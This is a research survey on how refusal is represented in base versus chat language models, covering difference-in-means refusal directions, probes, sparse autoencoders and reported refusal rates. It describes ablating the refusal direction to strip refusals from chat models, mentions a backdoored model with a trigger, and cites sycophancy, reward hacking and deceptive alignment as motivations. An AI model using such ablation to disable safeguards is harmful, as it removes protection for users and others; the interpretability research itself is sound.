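# Refusal and assistant-persona features in base models, and what they mean for model diffing

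## What does it mean to say that post-training added a feature?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers make an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further so that it follows instructions, holds a conversation and declines harmful requests. They may give it example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), train it on judgements about which of two answers is better (preference training), or reward it for good outputs (reinforcement learning). The result is a chat model, which many papers call an instruct model. The boundary between the stages is blurry because pretraining data may already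 include instructions and chat transcripts.

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, so researchers can compare the base model with the chat model. Comparing the models' internals is called model diffing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines it as the search for differences in features or circuits between two models. A feature is roughly an internal representation of a concept, and a circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a computation. The definition covers features that only one model has, as well as shared features that the two models use differently. A claim that post-training "added" a feature means that the chat model has it and the base model doesn't, and much of the difficulty lies in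 ruling out that both models have the feature but use it differently.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) give two reasons for model diffing in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. First, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) typically takes far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so those changes should be easier to understand than the whole network. Second, many worrying behaviours emerge during fine-tuning, such as sycophancy, reward hacking (scoring well on the training measure without doing the intended task), and deceptive alignment (behaving well in training while pursuing other ends). They ask whether diffing could have caught, before release, an OpenAI update that made a model absurdly sycophantic. In a footnote, they add that base models can probably show such behaviours too, and that fine-tuning likely changes how often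 they occur and what triggers them.

### Activations and directions

As a model processes a prompt, it holds a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. These are its activations, and a list of *d* numbers is also a point, or vector, in a space of *d* dimensions. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its results to a running total known as the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ computes

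h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the information at each position. The residual stream at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

Most numbers in the list don't stand for a single concept, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed vectors in the activation space along which a concept varies. If φ is such a direction, scaled to length one, the projection φᵀh measures how far the activation h extends along it. Adding more of φ to h should then push the model's output towards the concept. The idea that concepts work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

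Their definition of a feature is stricter than everyday usage because it requires a structure in activation space that both predicts the concept and causally affects it. Different experiments test these two requirements, and a study may well have run only one.

### Finding a direction and testing it

The standard example is refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and on harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream x at layer l and token position i, and subtracted one average from the other:

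μ(l, i) = average of x(l, i) over the harmful instructions

ν(l, i) = average of x(l, i) over the harmless instructions

r(l, i) = μ(l, i) − ν(l, i)

The vector r is the difference in means. Its direction is the one along which the two averages differ, and its length is the distance between them. The team used 128 instructions of each kind. They recorded activations at the template tokens after the instruction, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. At these tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not yet begun to answer. This produced one candidate vector for each layer and token position. The team tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, while changing little else.

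A researcher can apply the subtraction to a base model that complies with every request, in which case the resulting vector may track harmfulness but not a tendency to refuse. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 blog post by the same team, acknowledges that even for chat models, "refusal direction" is a name of convenience, and the vector might represent harm, danger, or something that nobody can interpret.

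Two interventions test what the direction does. Steering, which Arditi and colleagues do by what they call activation addition, replaces x with x + r at the layer where r came from. Ablation removes the direction by replacing x with x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) at every layer and position, where r̂ is r scaled to length one, so that the projection on r̂ is always zero. Across 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, ablation sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and addition made the models refuse harmless ones. With the vector added, Google's Gemma 7B chat model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

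A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. Probing doesn't intervene on the model. A flexible enough probe can succeed by fitting chance patterns in the data, so careful researchers also train one on randomly assigned labels and report how much better the real probe does.

Difference in means and probes both need someone to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not. It learns a dictionary D of directions, usually many more than the activation space has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation as h ≈ Dz, where z is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. In the classic version, training minimises

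‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises the total size of the coefficients, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts on which it activates. A crosscoder extends the method to two models at once and gives each latent a separate direction in each model.

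### Present, used, expressed

A feature is *present* in a model if we can read it from the activations. It is *used* if intervening on it changes the output, and *expressed* if it shows in the model's behaviour without intervention. The claim "the base model already has a refusal feature" could mean any of these, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A probe can show that information about a property P is present in a model's activations, but Barez and colleagues list "the model uses P" among the conclusions that nobody should draw from a probe alone. They also describe a case in which a probe was still useful. Researchers had a model with a planted backdoor, which behaved normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024, switched on a harmful policy. The researchers computed a direction from generic pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no to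 whether it is doing something dangerous. This direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, which makes it good enough for an alarm but doesn't show whether it plays any part in producing the bad behaviour. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, since it may be there in a form that the probe cannot pick up.

Evidence that a model uses a feature comes from interventions. Ablation tests whether the model's output normally depends on the feature's direction, while steering tests whether later layers would respond if that direction were more active than usual. A base model could pass the steering test and fail the ablation test, but papers that report only steering sometimes describe the feature as "used" without saying which sense they mean. Both tests can mislead. Ablation may have no effect because the model carries the same information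 elsewhere, and steering can produce the intended behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

Expression seems the easiest to check, because it requires only prompts and a way of scoring the answers. But it varies with the prompt, and it is weak evidence about mechanism, since a model may refuse a request without relying on the direction that a researcher has extracted.

### Create, strengthen, redirect, rotate

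Suppose that a feature does look different after post-training. There are at least four things that training could have done to it.

Post-training could have *created* the feature, so that the chat model represents a concept that the base model did not represent at all. This is what "added" ordinarily suggests, and it is the hardest of the four possibilities to establish, because it requires showing that the base model has no such representation. Barez and colleagues point out that when an SAE finds a feature in a fine-tuned model but not in the original, the original may still have representations that could steer it towards the same behaviour.

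Training could have *strengthened* the feature, so that the same direction responds more strongly to the same inputs. Or it could have *redirected* the feature, so that a direction the base model already had now responds to new triggers. For example, a direction might be active in the base model when a character in a novel turns down a bribe, and in the chat model when a user asks for something illegal. Dumas and colleagues note that an SAE trained on the chat model alone will tend to miss latents that the chat model reuses in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder will learn chat-specific latents for them. The same change can therefore be missed in one analysis and appear as a new feature in another.

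Finally, training could have *rotated* the feature, so that the same concept, with the same triggers, now lies along a different direction. Barez and colleagues report that feature directions keep drifting during pretraining after their meaning has settled, and that a probe or SAE trained at one checkpoint performs worse at another. Dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish a rotated feature from a new one, so the survey recommends treating every supposedly model-exclusive feature as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

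### An example with invented numbers

Suppose both models have the same refusal direction, and each model refuses once the projection on it reaches 5. Let the average projections be as follows:

| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chat model | 1 | 9 | 8 |

A researcher who reads only the outputs will see the base model comply with a typical harmful request and the chat model refuse it, and will conclude that post-training taught the model to refuse. A second researcher, who measures projections, will find that the base model already separated harmful from harmless requests and that post-training quadrupled the gap. A third trains a probe on each model to tell the two kinds of request apart. If individual requests scatter only slightly around the averages, say with a standard deviation of 0.25, both probes will be right almost every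 time, and the third researcher will report no change.

None of the three is mistaken, because the outputs show whether the feature is expressed, the probe tests whether it is present, and the projections show that it grew stronger. The probe's result also depends on the noise. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best cut-off classifies about 84% of requests correctly in the base model and over 99.9% in the chat model, so the probe would now detect a change. With the same noise, roughly 2% of harmful requests would score above 5 in the base model, so it would occasionally refuse.

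Ablating the direction in the base model doesn't change its typical answer, because the value was already too low for a refusal at 3 and ablation only lowers it to 0. The model therefore appears not to use the feature. But adding the chat model's difference vector, which has length 8, raises a harmless request in the base model from 1 to 9 and produces a refusal. The base model's own vector has length 2 and raises the same request only to 3, which is too low. Researchers could therefore succeed or fail at steering this base model depending on which model's vector they used and how much they scaled it.

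Other changes in post-training would give the same chat behaviour. Post-training might have left the average projections at 1 and 3 but lowered the refusal threshold from 5 to 2. The projections would then show no change, because only the later layers' response to them would be different. Alternatively, post-training might have widened the gap between the averages to 8 and rotated its direction. If the new direction were 60 degrees from the old one, the gap would measure only 4 along the old direction. At 90 degrees it would measure zero, and a researcher still using the base model's direction would report that the contrast had disappeared, even though the model refuses nearly every harmful request.

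### The assumption about refusal in 2024

Much of the early work on refusal directions assumed that refusal comes from post-training. The April 2024 post states this in a footnote, while explaining why a search for a refusal circuit had yielded little. The footnote refers to recent research that suggested fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, and that it refines existing circuits or shifts activations towards particular regions more than it builds anything new. It then describes refusal as "a behavior developed exclusively during fine-tuning, rather than pre-training". Together, these claims describe refusal as a new behaviour that relies mostly on mechanisms the model already had before fine-tuning.

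In an appendix to the full paper, which followed in June, Arditi and colleagues write that base models do not refuse harmful requests. They also find that the refusal direction already exists in base models, and they suggest that fine-tuning repurposed it. On this account, the feature was present but not expressed before post-training, and post-training came closer to redirecting it than to creating it. The claim about behaviour was too strong, because some base models do refuse harmful requests.

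## Do base models refuse harmful requests?

Many do, but how often varies from almost never to almost always. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the model, to the base and chat versions of three recent open models. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5% of them and the chat version refused 100%. The base and chat rates were 47.5% and 96% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and 29.5% and 85.5% for Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. On these figures, post-training raised Ministral's refusal rate by 56 percentage points but Qwen's by only 2.5.

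OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is near the other extreme. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested five successive OLMo checkpoints on 60 requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions. The base checkpoint refused very few of them, while the other four, starting with the one saved after supervised fine-tuning, refused nearly all. For OLMo, the 2024 assumption that refusal first appears in post-training is therefore roughly right about behaviour.

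*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found rates in between for two slightly older base models. On 159 requests from HarmBench, another standard set, Llama-3-8B refused 55% and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 61%. The paper also reports a rate for Mistral 7B, but for the instruction-tuned version, because the base version did not reliably follow the instruction format. That figure therefore isn't evidence about a base model. Any model has to treat the prompt as a request and attempt some reply before the reply can be scored as a refusal.

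One more measurement, from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), covers a model that Peng and colleagues also tested.

| Base model | Harmful requests | Base refused | Chat refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 200, GuidedBench | 97.5% | 100% | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200, GuidedBench | 47.5% | 96% | Peng and colleagues |
| Ministral-3-8B | 200, GuidedBench | 29.5% | 85.5% | Peng and colleagues |
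| Qwen-2.5-7B | 159, HarmBench | 61% | – | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 159, HarmBench | 55% | – | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 21% | 98% | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |
| OLMo | 60, AdvBench | little | nearly all | *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* |

Two teams measured Llama-3.1-8B and got refusal rates of 47.5% and 21%. The gap is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Since the model is the same, the gap must come from which requests the teams chose, how they laid out the prompt, or what they counted as a refusal.

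The choice of requests alone can greatly change the results. Yu and colleagues also ran their base models' answers through Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. It flagged 7.5% of the Qwen-2.5-7B base model's answers as unsafe on AdvBench, 34% on HarmBench, and 61.5% on a set of harmful XSTest requests that are worded similarly to harmless ones. For the Llama-3-8B base model, the figures were 53%, 50% and 64.5%. A researcher who used only AdvBench would conclude that Qwen's base model was fairly safe and Llama's was not, but the two differ by only three percentage points on XSTest.

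### The three model pairs of 2024

The result that changed researchers' minds is older than any of these. The post *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, September 2024) tested the assumption that models learn to refuse only in fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues write that they had held this assumption themselves.

They compared three base models with their chat versions: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat counterpart is Vicuna 7B. Each model received 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public set. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so each request produced one repeatable answer. A refusal rate of 48% therefore means that the model refused 48 of the 100 requests, not that it has a 48% chance of refusing any particular one. A completion counted as a refusal if it opened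 with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, so the other two base models must also have averaged close to half. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* later reported refusal rates of 85% for the same Qwen chat model and 98% for the Gemma one, measured with a similar phrase-matching score.

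With 100 requests, a rate near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Kissane and colleagues advise against relying on the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably. The difference between harmful and harmless requests is more reliable. If the base models had apologized at random, or whenever they were confused, they should have refused far more than 3% of the harmless requests.

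Researchers have to make more choices when prompting a base model than a chat model, which comes with its own template. Qwen's base model worked with the Qwen chat template, but Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the team added colons to the template and changed the replying party's label from "model" to "assistant". The "assistant" label may itself encourage refusals. For LLaMA 1, the team kept bare labels for the user and the assistant but dropped Vicuna's system prompt (an opening text that describes the conversation) so that it couldn't influence the base model's responses.

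Kissane and colleagues credit earlier evidence to Qi, Panda and colleagues, whose paper *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* appeared in June 2024. Qi and colleagues gave base models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. GPT-4 rated 68.6% of the answers from Llama 2 7B as harmful, and 85.4% of those from the first Gemma 7B. The remaining 31% and 15% were not necessarily refusals, since a base model that rambles or changes the subject also produces a harmless answer. Kissane and colleagues cite correspondence with an author of that paper as their source that these base models did refuse. They claim their steering results and their comparison of models from before and after ChatGPT as new, but don't claim to be the first to establish that base models refuse.

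### Counting refusals

Phrase matching works better for detecting refusals in chat models than in base models. Post-training gives chat models a narrow set of refusal openings. Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2's 7B chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of their harmful requests, and that a Gemma 7B chat model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Base models don't have a standard set of openings and may refuse in words that a phrase list doesn't include. Kissane and colleagues expected to miss some refusals for this reason, and also checked completions by hand.

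*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports the same problem in tests of fine-tuned models. Pattern matching undercounted refusals by an amount that varied with each model's style, so another language model did the grading instead. If the undercount is larger for base models than for chat models, as seems likely, the gap between 48% and 90% overstates how much post-training changed refusal rates.

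But the lists can also overcount refusals. The list in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* includes "I don't" and "I am not", so a reply that opens with "I don't know" counts as a refusal whether or not the request was harmful.

A reply may also open with a refusal and then comply with the request. Yu and colleagues applied a refusal classifier to the first 150 characters of each answer, after removing any repetition of the prompt and cutting the text where a new conversation turn began. By their percentages, the classifier marked 88 of the Llama-3-8B base model's 159 HarmBench answers as refusals, while Llama Guard marked 77 of the same answers as harmful. These add up to 165, so at least six answers must have received both labels. For Qwen-2.5-7B the counts were 97 and 52, so at least ten answers received neither label. Because a base model's answer can be both a refusal and harmful, or neither,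 studies that report only one of the two measures are hard to compare with studies that report the other.

### Models from before ChatGPT

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 could be copying ChatGPT refusals that were in their pretraining data. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, before either model came out, and people soon posted its answers, including refusals, all over the web.

Kissane and colleagues used LLaMA 1 to test whether ChatGPT outputs in the training data explain these refusals. All of the model's web text dates from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Other sources, such as code and books, make up under 10% of the mixture and probably contain nothing in ChatGPT's style. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests. They also mention Llama 2, whose knowledge cutoff of September 2022 predates ChatGPT.

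Many refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models resembled a chat model's. LLaMA 1's were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna gave long, moralising explanations. When the team steered LLaMA 1 with a direction taken from its own activations, it often responded that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, which the team calls an "incompetent refusal".

It is debatable whether an incompetent refusal should be counted as a refusal. Someone who asks for malware and reads "I don't know how to do that" has received no malware, which is a good outcome for a safety test. But the reply is weaker evidence about what the base model represents, because the model may be predicting a speaker who lacks the knowledge rather than one who objects to the request. LLaMA 1 was also a weak model that sometimes repeated the instruction, and the authors accept that its lower ability, rather than the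 absence of ChatGPT text in its training data, could explain why it behaved differently from the newer models.

A commenter on the post doubted that Qwen and Gemma were base models in the usual sense and suggested trying Pythia, a model family from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public dataset that predates ChatGPT by about two years. One of the post's authors then tested Pythia 12B. With bare labels for the user and the assistant, the model refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense.

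The same author then added Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The refusal rate rose to 100%, although many of these were incompetent refusals. The system prompt doesn't mention refusing or safety, and the weights were identical in both runs. The author gave no refusal rate for harmless requests under the longer prompt, so Pythia may have begun to decline everything.

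### Why would a base model refuse?

Leaked chat transcripts can't fully explain why base models refuse, because LLaMA 1 and Pythia refuse without having been trained on them. The transcripts are still a good explanation for how later base models word their refusals, and perhaps for part of how often they refuse. To separate the effect of leaked text from that of general ability, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with chat transcripts in the data and once without. Comparing LLaMA 1 with Gemma 2 can't separate these effects, because the two models differ in size, data and much else.

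Ordinary web text is another possible source of these refusals. A co-author of the post guessed that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common online. This fits the incompetent refusals well, because people on forums often say they don't know how to do something.

Qi and colleagues supported part of the idea by forcing base models to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and letting them continue. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. They point out that continuing a refusal once it has begun is a natural pattern in language, which a model should already have learned in pretraining. But because they supplied the opening words, the experiment doesn't explain why a base model would choose them on its own. If refusals were merely common on the web, they should also turn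 up after harmless requests. The web explanation must also assume that people decline more often when asked for help with a crime, which is plausible, but none of these studies checked it.

A third possible explanation is that refusals result from next-token prediction. If the text looks like a conversation with an assistant and the user has just asked for something illegal, a refusal is a likely next line. This would explain why the models mostly refuse harmful requests. It also fits Pythia's jump from 13% to 100%, since only the description of the speaker changed. Another reader searched the Pile for examples of Pythia's refusal, found none, and thought it hard to imagine a human writing it. This is evidence against simple copying, but the model could still be composing a new line for a character.

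If the prediction account is right, changing the speaker's label should change the refusal rate. Someone in the same discussion remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant", but nobody there reported testing this. OLMo is hard to reconcile with this account and the web-text one, because its base model was presumably trained on many apologies and conversations with assistants. It might refuse more with a prompt like Vicuna's, since that prompt raised Pythia's refusal rate so much.

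Lastly, developers may have shaped the pretraining data for safety. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce the risk of unsafe outputs. A filter that removed texts in which someone answers a harmful request, but kept those in which someone declines, would make refusals a larger share of the data. A commenter proposed this explanation for Gemma 2 and later withdrew it because LLaMA 1 refused too. LLaMA 1 shows that refusal doesn't require such filtering, but filtering could still raise the rate. Peng and colleagues suggest that filtering or explicit safety examples might explain why their three base models refuse, including Qwen3.5 with its 97.5% refusal rate, but they didn't test either explanation.

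Some developers now add generated refusals to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a pretraining dataset of generated dialogues in which a user asks for help with things like hacking, fraud or harassment, and the reply explains why the request is harmful. Training on RefuseWeb exposes a base model to the same kind of refusals that post-training normally teaches.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that such data can change a base model. Its researchers trained models with and without regular safety reflections in pretraining, then tested them on JB-Completions before any supervised fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model, 2.92% with the reflections, and 1.01% with a variant of the method. The test measures how often attacks succeed, so it doesn't show how many of the safe outputs were refusals.

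## Is it the same refusal mechanism in both models?

A base model and its chat version may both refuse a request but compute the refusal differently. Researchers test this by intervening in one model with the refusal direction from the other. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the two activation spaces have the same dimensions and a vector from one model can be used directly in the other. Forward transfer uses the base model's direction in the chat model, and backward transfer uses the chat model's direction in the base model. If post-training did not change the mechanism, both should work. For refusal, forward transfer has been much less reliable than backward transfer.

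### Ablation as a causal test

Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction by its effects on behaviour. This matters because harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic, vocabulary and tone, so many directions separate them. They used steering to test whether the chosen direction is sufficient for refusal, and ablation to test whether it is necessary. They ran the final tests on new prompts, because the best score among many candidates is partly due to luck on the prompts used for selection.

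A drop in refusals after ablation could also mean that the intervention had damaged the model, or had changed only its stock refusal phrases. Arditi and colleagues searched the answers for refusal phrases and had Llama Guard 2 judge whether the answers were harmful. The altered models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but their scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

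The prompt can affect how necessary the direction is for refusal. With the direction removed, Llama 2's 7B chat model complied with 79.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default system prompt. Under that prompt, something other than this direction was still making the model refuse.

The selection is harder in base models. If a model refuses only one harmful request in five, there are few refusals for ablation to remove, so ablation does little to help choose between candidates.

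### Chat directions in base models

Kissane and colleagues ran both interventions on their three base models. From 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they computed one refusal vector in each base model and another in its chat version. They added each vector to the base model at the layer it came from, scaled by a tunable coefficient. Steering raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests from an average of 48% to over 88%, but the models also began to refuse harmless requests. The base and chat vectors usually led to slightly different wordings.

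Ablation tests whether the base models normally rely on these directions, and the results differed among the three models. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The team concludes that fine-tuning reinforced a mechanism these two models already used.

In the LLaMA 1 7B base model, ablation didn't work. In Vicuna, its chat version, ablating Vicuna's own direction worked, but ablating the base model's direction did not. Kissane and colleagues suggest that refusal in LLaMA 1 may not depend on a single direction, and that fine-tuning changed the mechanism more in this family than in the other two.

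### Base directions in chat models

Du, Li and colleagues examined forward transfer in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Their main comparison is between the Llama 3.1 8B base model, Meta's chat version (Instruct), and Tulu 3 SFT, which another team made from the same base model by supervised fine-tuning alone. They computed a direction in each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then tested it on 100 of each by ablating it on the harmful requests and adding it on the harmless ones.

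| Model tested | Direction used | Harmful requests refused (ablation) | Harmless requests refused (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Its own | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | None | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | Its own | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | None | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Its own | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

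The base direction has almost no effect in the Instruct model. Adding it produces a refusal rate of 8%, compared with 100% for the Instruct model's own direction and 98% for the SFT model's. The base direction also has a very low cosine similarity with the other two. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Adding the base direction to the SFT model, however, makes it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% when the same vector is added to the base model. The paper's summary mentions only "limited forward transferability", and the main text says that the base direction generally fails to steer either post-trained model. Both understate the SFT result, which an appendix discusses as an abnormal case.

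In the appendix, Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may be unusually prone to refusing, and that direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of preference training used for Instruct, may have reduced this tendency. But Instruct and Tulu 3 SFT were fine-tuned separately from the same base model, so they differ in their fine-tuning data as well as in whether they had DPO, and comparing them can't isolate DPO's effect. A useful control would be to add a random vector of the same length. If that also made the SFT model refuse, the 85% would reflect how easily the model is made to refuse and would be little evidence about the base direction.

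In the ablation column, removing the base model's own direction lowers its refusals only from 21% to 17%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 100 prompts. Like LLaMA 1, this base model passes the steering test but fails the ablation test. The SFT model still refuses 79% of harmful requests without its own direction, so the base direction's failure to lower that model's refusal rate is weaker evidence than it seems.

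Du and colleagues also tested two of the model pairs that Kissane and colleagues had used. Adding the base model's direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 27% in Qwen's chat model and from 2% to 9% in Gemma's. Adding the chat models' own directions raised them to 68% and 75%, respectively. Ablating the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13% in Qwen's chat model, nearly as low as the 4% reached by ablating its own direction. In Gemma's, refusals fell only from 98% to 87%. The paper describes this transfer as not very successful, which is fair for Gemma but not for ablation in Qwen.

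### Truthfulness as a comparison

Du and colleagues' work on truthfulness rules out the possibility that post-training scrambled the activation space, which would make forward transfer fail for every feature. They computed the difference between the mean activations on true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on false ones. The resulting directions were very similar in the base, SFT and Instruct models.

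They also used these directions as probes, building each from five datasets and testing it on a sixth. On Instruct's activations, the base model's probe always scored within four percentage points of Instruct's own, and it scored higher on three of the six datasets.

For steering, they measured how far adding the direction moved a model from answering "FALSE" to answering "TRUE". If P is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" on false statements, and P′ is the same quantity after steering, the effect is

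(P′ − P) / (1 − P)

A score of 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch. A matching formula covers true statements. In the Instruct model, its own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88 depending on the dataset, and the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90. The two scores never differed by more than 0.04.

The comparison between truthfulness and refusal isn't perfectly matched. All three Llama truthfulness directions came from the same layer and from the last token of the statement, but the selection procedure for refusal chose the fourth token from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in Instruct. The base model's prompt ended with a plain "Assistant:" label, so its fourth-last token was probably at or near the end of the request. Part of the low similarity may therefore come from comparing activations taken while the model is still processing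 the request with activations taken just before it answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen and Gemma directions came from the same layer and token in both the base and chat models, and adding the base direction still had a much weaker effect than adding the chat model's own.

### How far apart are the directions?

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the refusal directions in the base and chat versions of OLMo 3 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.155, which is an angle of about 81 degrees. The two directions are weakly related, since unrelated directions drawn to match the spread of the model's activations stayed below 0.070 in 95% of cases. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so noise doesn't explain the low similarity. Across 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining,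 the base direction settled into its final form, but its similarity to the later chat direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so it wasn't gradually approaching the chat direction.

To see how interventions transfer at such an angle, let b and c be unit vectors along the base and chat directions, with cosine similarity ρ. Adding a vector of length s along b moves an activation by ρs along c. If an activation has length s along c, ablating b leaves (1 − ρ²)s of it. With ρ = 0.155, ablating the base direction leaves 97.6% of the chat model's signal, and removing half of it would require a ρ of about 0.71. By this calculation, Qwen's two directions must be much closer together than OLMo's, unless ablating the base direction in early layers stops the chat direction from forming later.

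Fine-tuning experiments support the idea that post-training moves the direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B on example answers, on example answers with written reasoning about safety, or on preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. Training with written reasoning gave the most distinct direction. Because the direction depends on the training method, there may be no single "chat" refusal direction that a base model could already have.

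In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets found no working refusal direction in the base checkpoint of the smaller OLMo 2 1B, which rarely refused. A working direction was present after supervised fine-tuning, and it stayed aligned with the final model's refusal direction.

### Why backward transfer can work when forward transfer fails

The results of Kissane and Du mostly don't conflict, and both can be true of the same pair of base and post-trained models, because they come from different interventions. Kissane and colleagues intervened mainly in base models and showed that a direction taken from the chat model can make them refuse. Du and colleagues intervened in post-trained models and showed that a direction taken from the base model often can't make them refuse.

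The angle between the directions can't explain the asymmetry, because it is the same whichever model comes first. The vectors' lengths might, since the chat model separates harmful from harmless requests more widely and so has a longer vector. Kissane and colleagues could tune how strongly they steered, but Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, and a longer base vector might have produced more refusals in the chat models. However, ablation doesn't depend on length, and it mostly failed in the chat versions of Llama and Gemma, so steering strength explains only part of the asymmetry.

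Post-training could also have added a new refusal mechanism while leaving the old one in place. In Gemma, ablation ended the base model's refusals, but ablating the base direction barely affected the chat model. A chat model with both mechanisms would behave this way, because the new one would still work after the old one was removed.

Backward transfer might even succeed in a base model with no refusal mechanism of its own. Labunets analyses what happens when a model trains on refusals that all start with the same token *r*. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

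g = −w_r + Wp

Here w_r is the output vector for that token, and Wp is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so towards w_r. When thousands of examples begin with "I'm sorry", they all push activations towards the output vectors for those words. Labunets found that such updates partly match the final refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B. If a chat direction includes a push towards "sorry", adding it to the base model could make that word more likely even if the base model doesn't connect harm with refusing.

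### Harmfulness without refusal

Another way to reconcile the results is to suppose that base models represent harmfulness, and post-training teaches them to refuse when they detect it. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this account in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. Using simple classifiers on activations, they found that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining and can tell malicious from normal inputs in early layers. Alignment training then connects those concepts, through the middle layers, to the tokens that begin a refusal.

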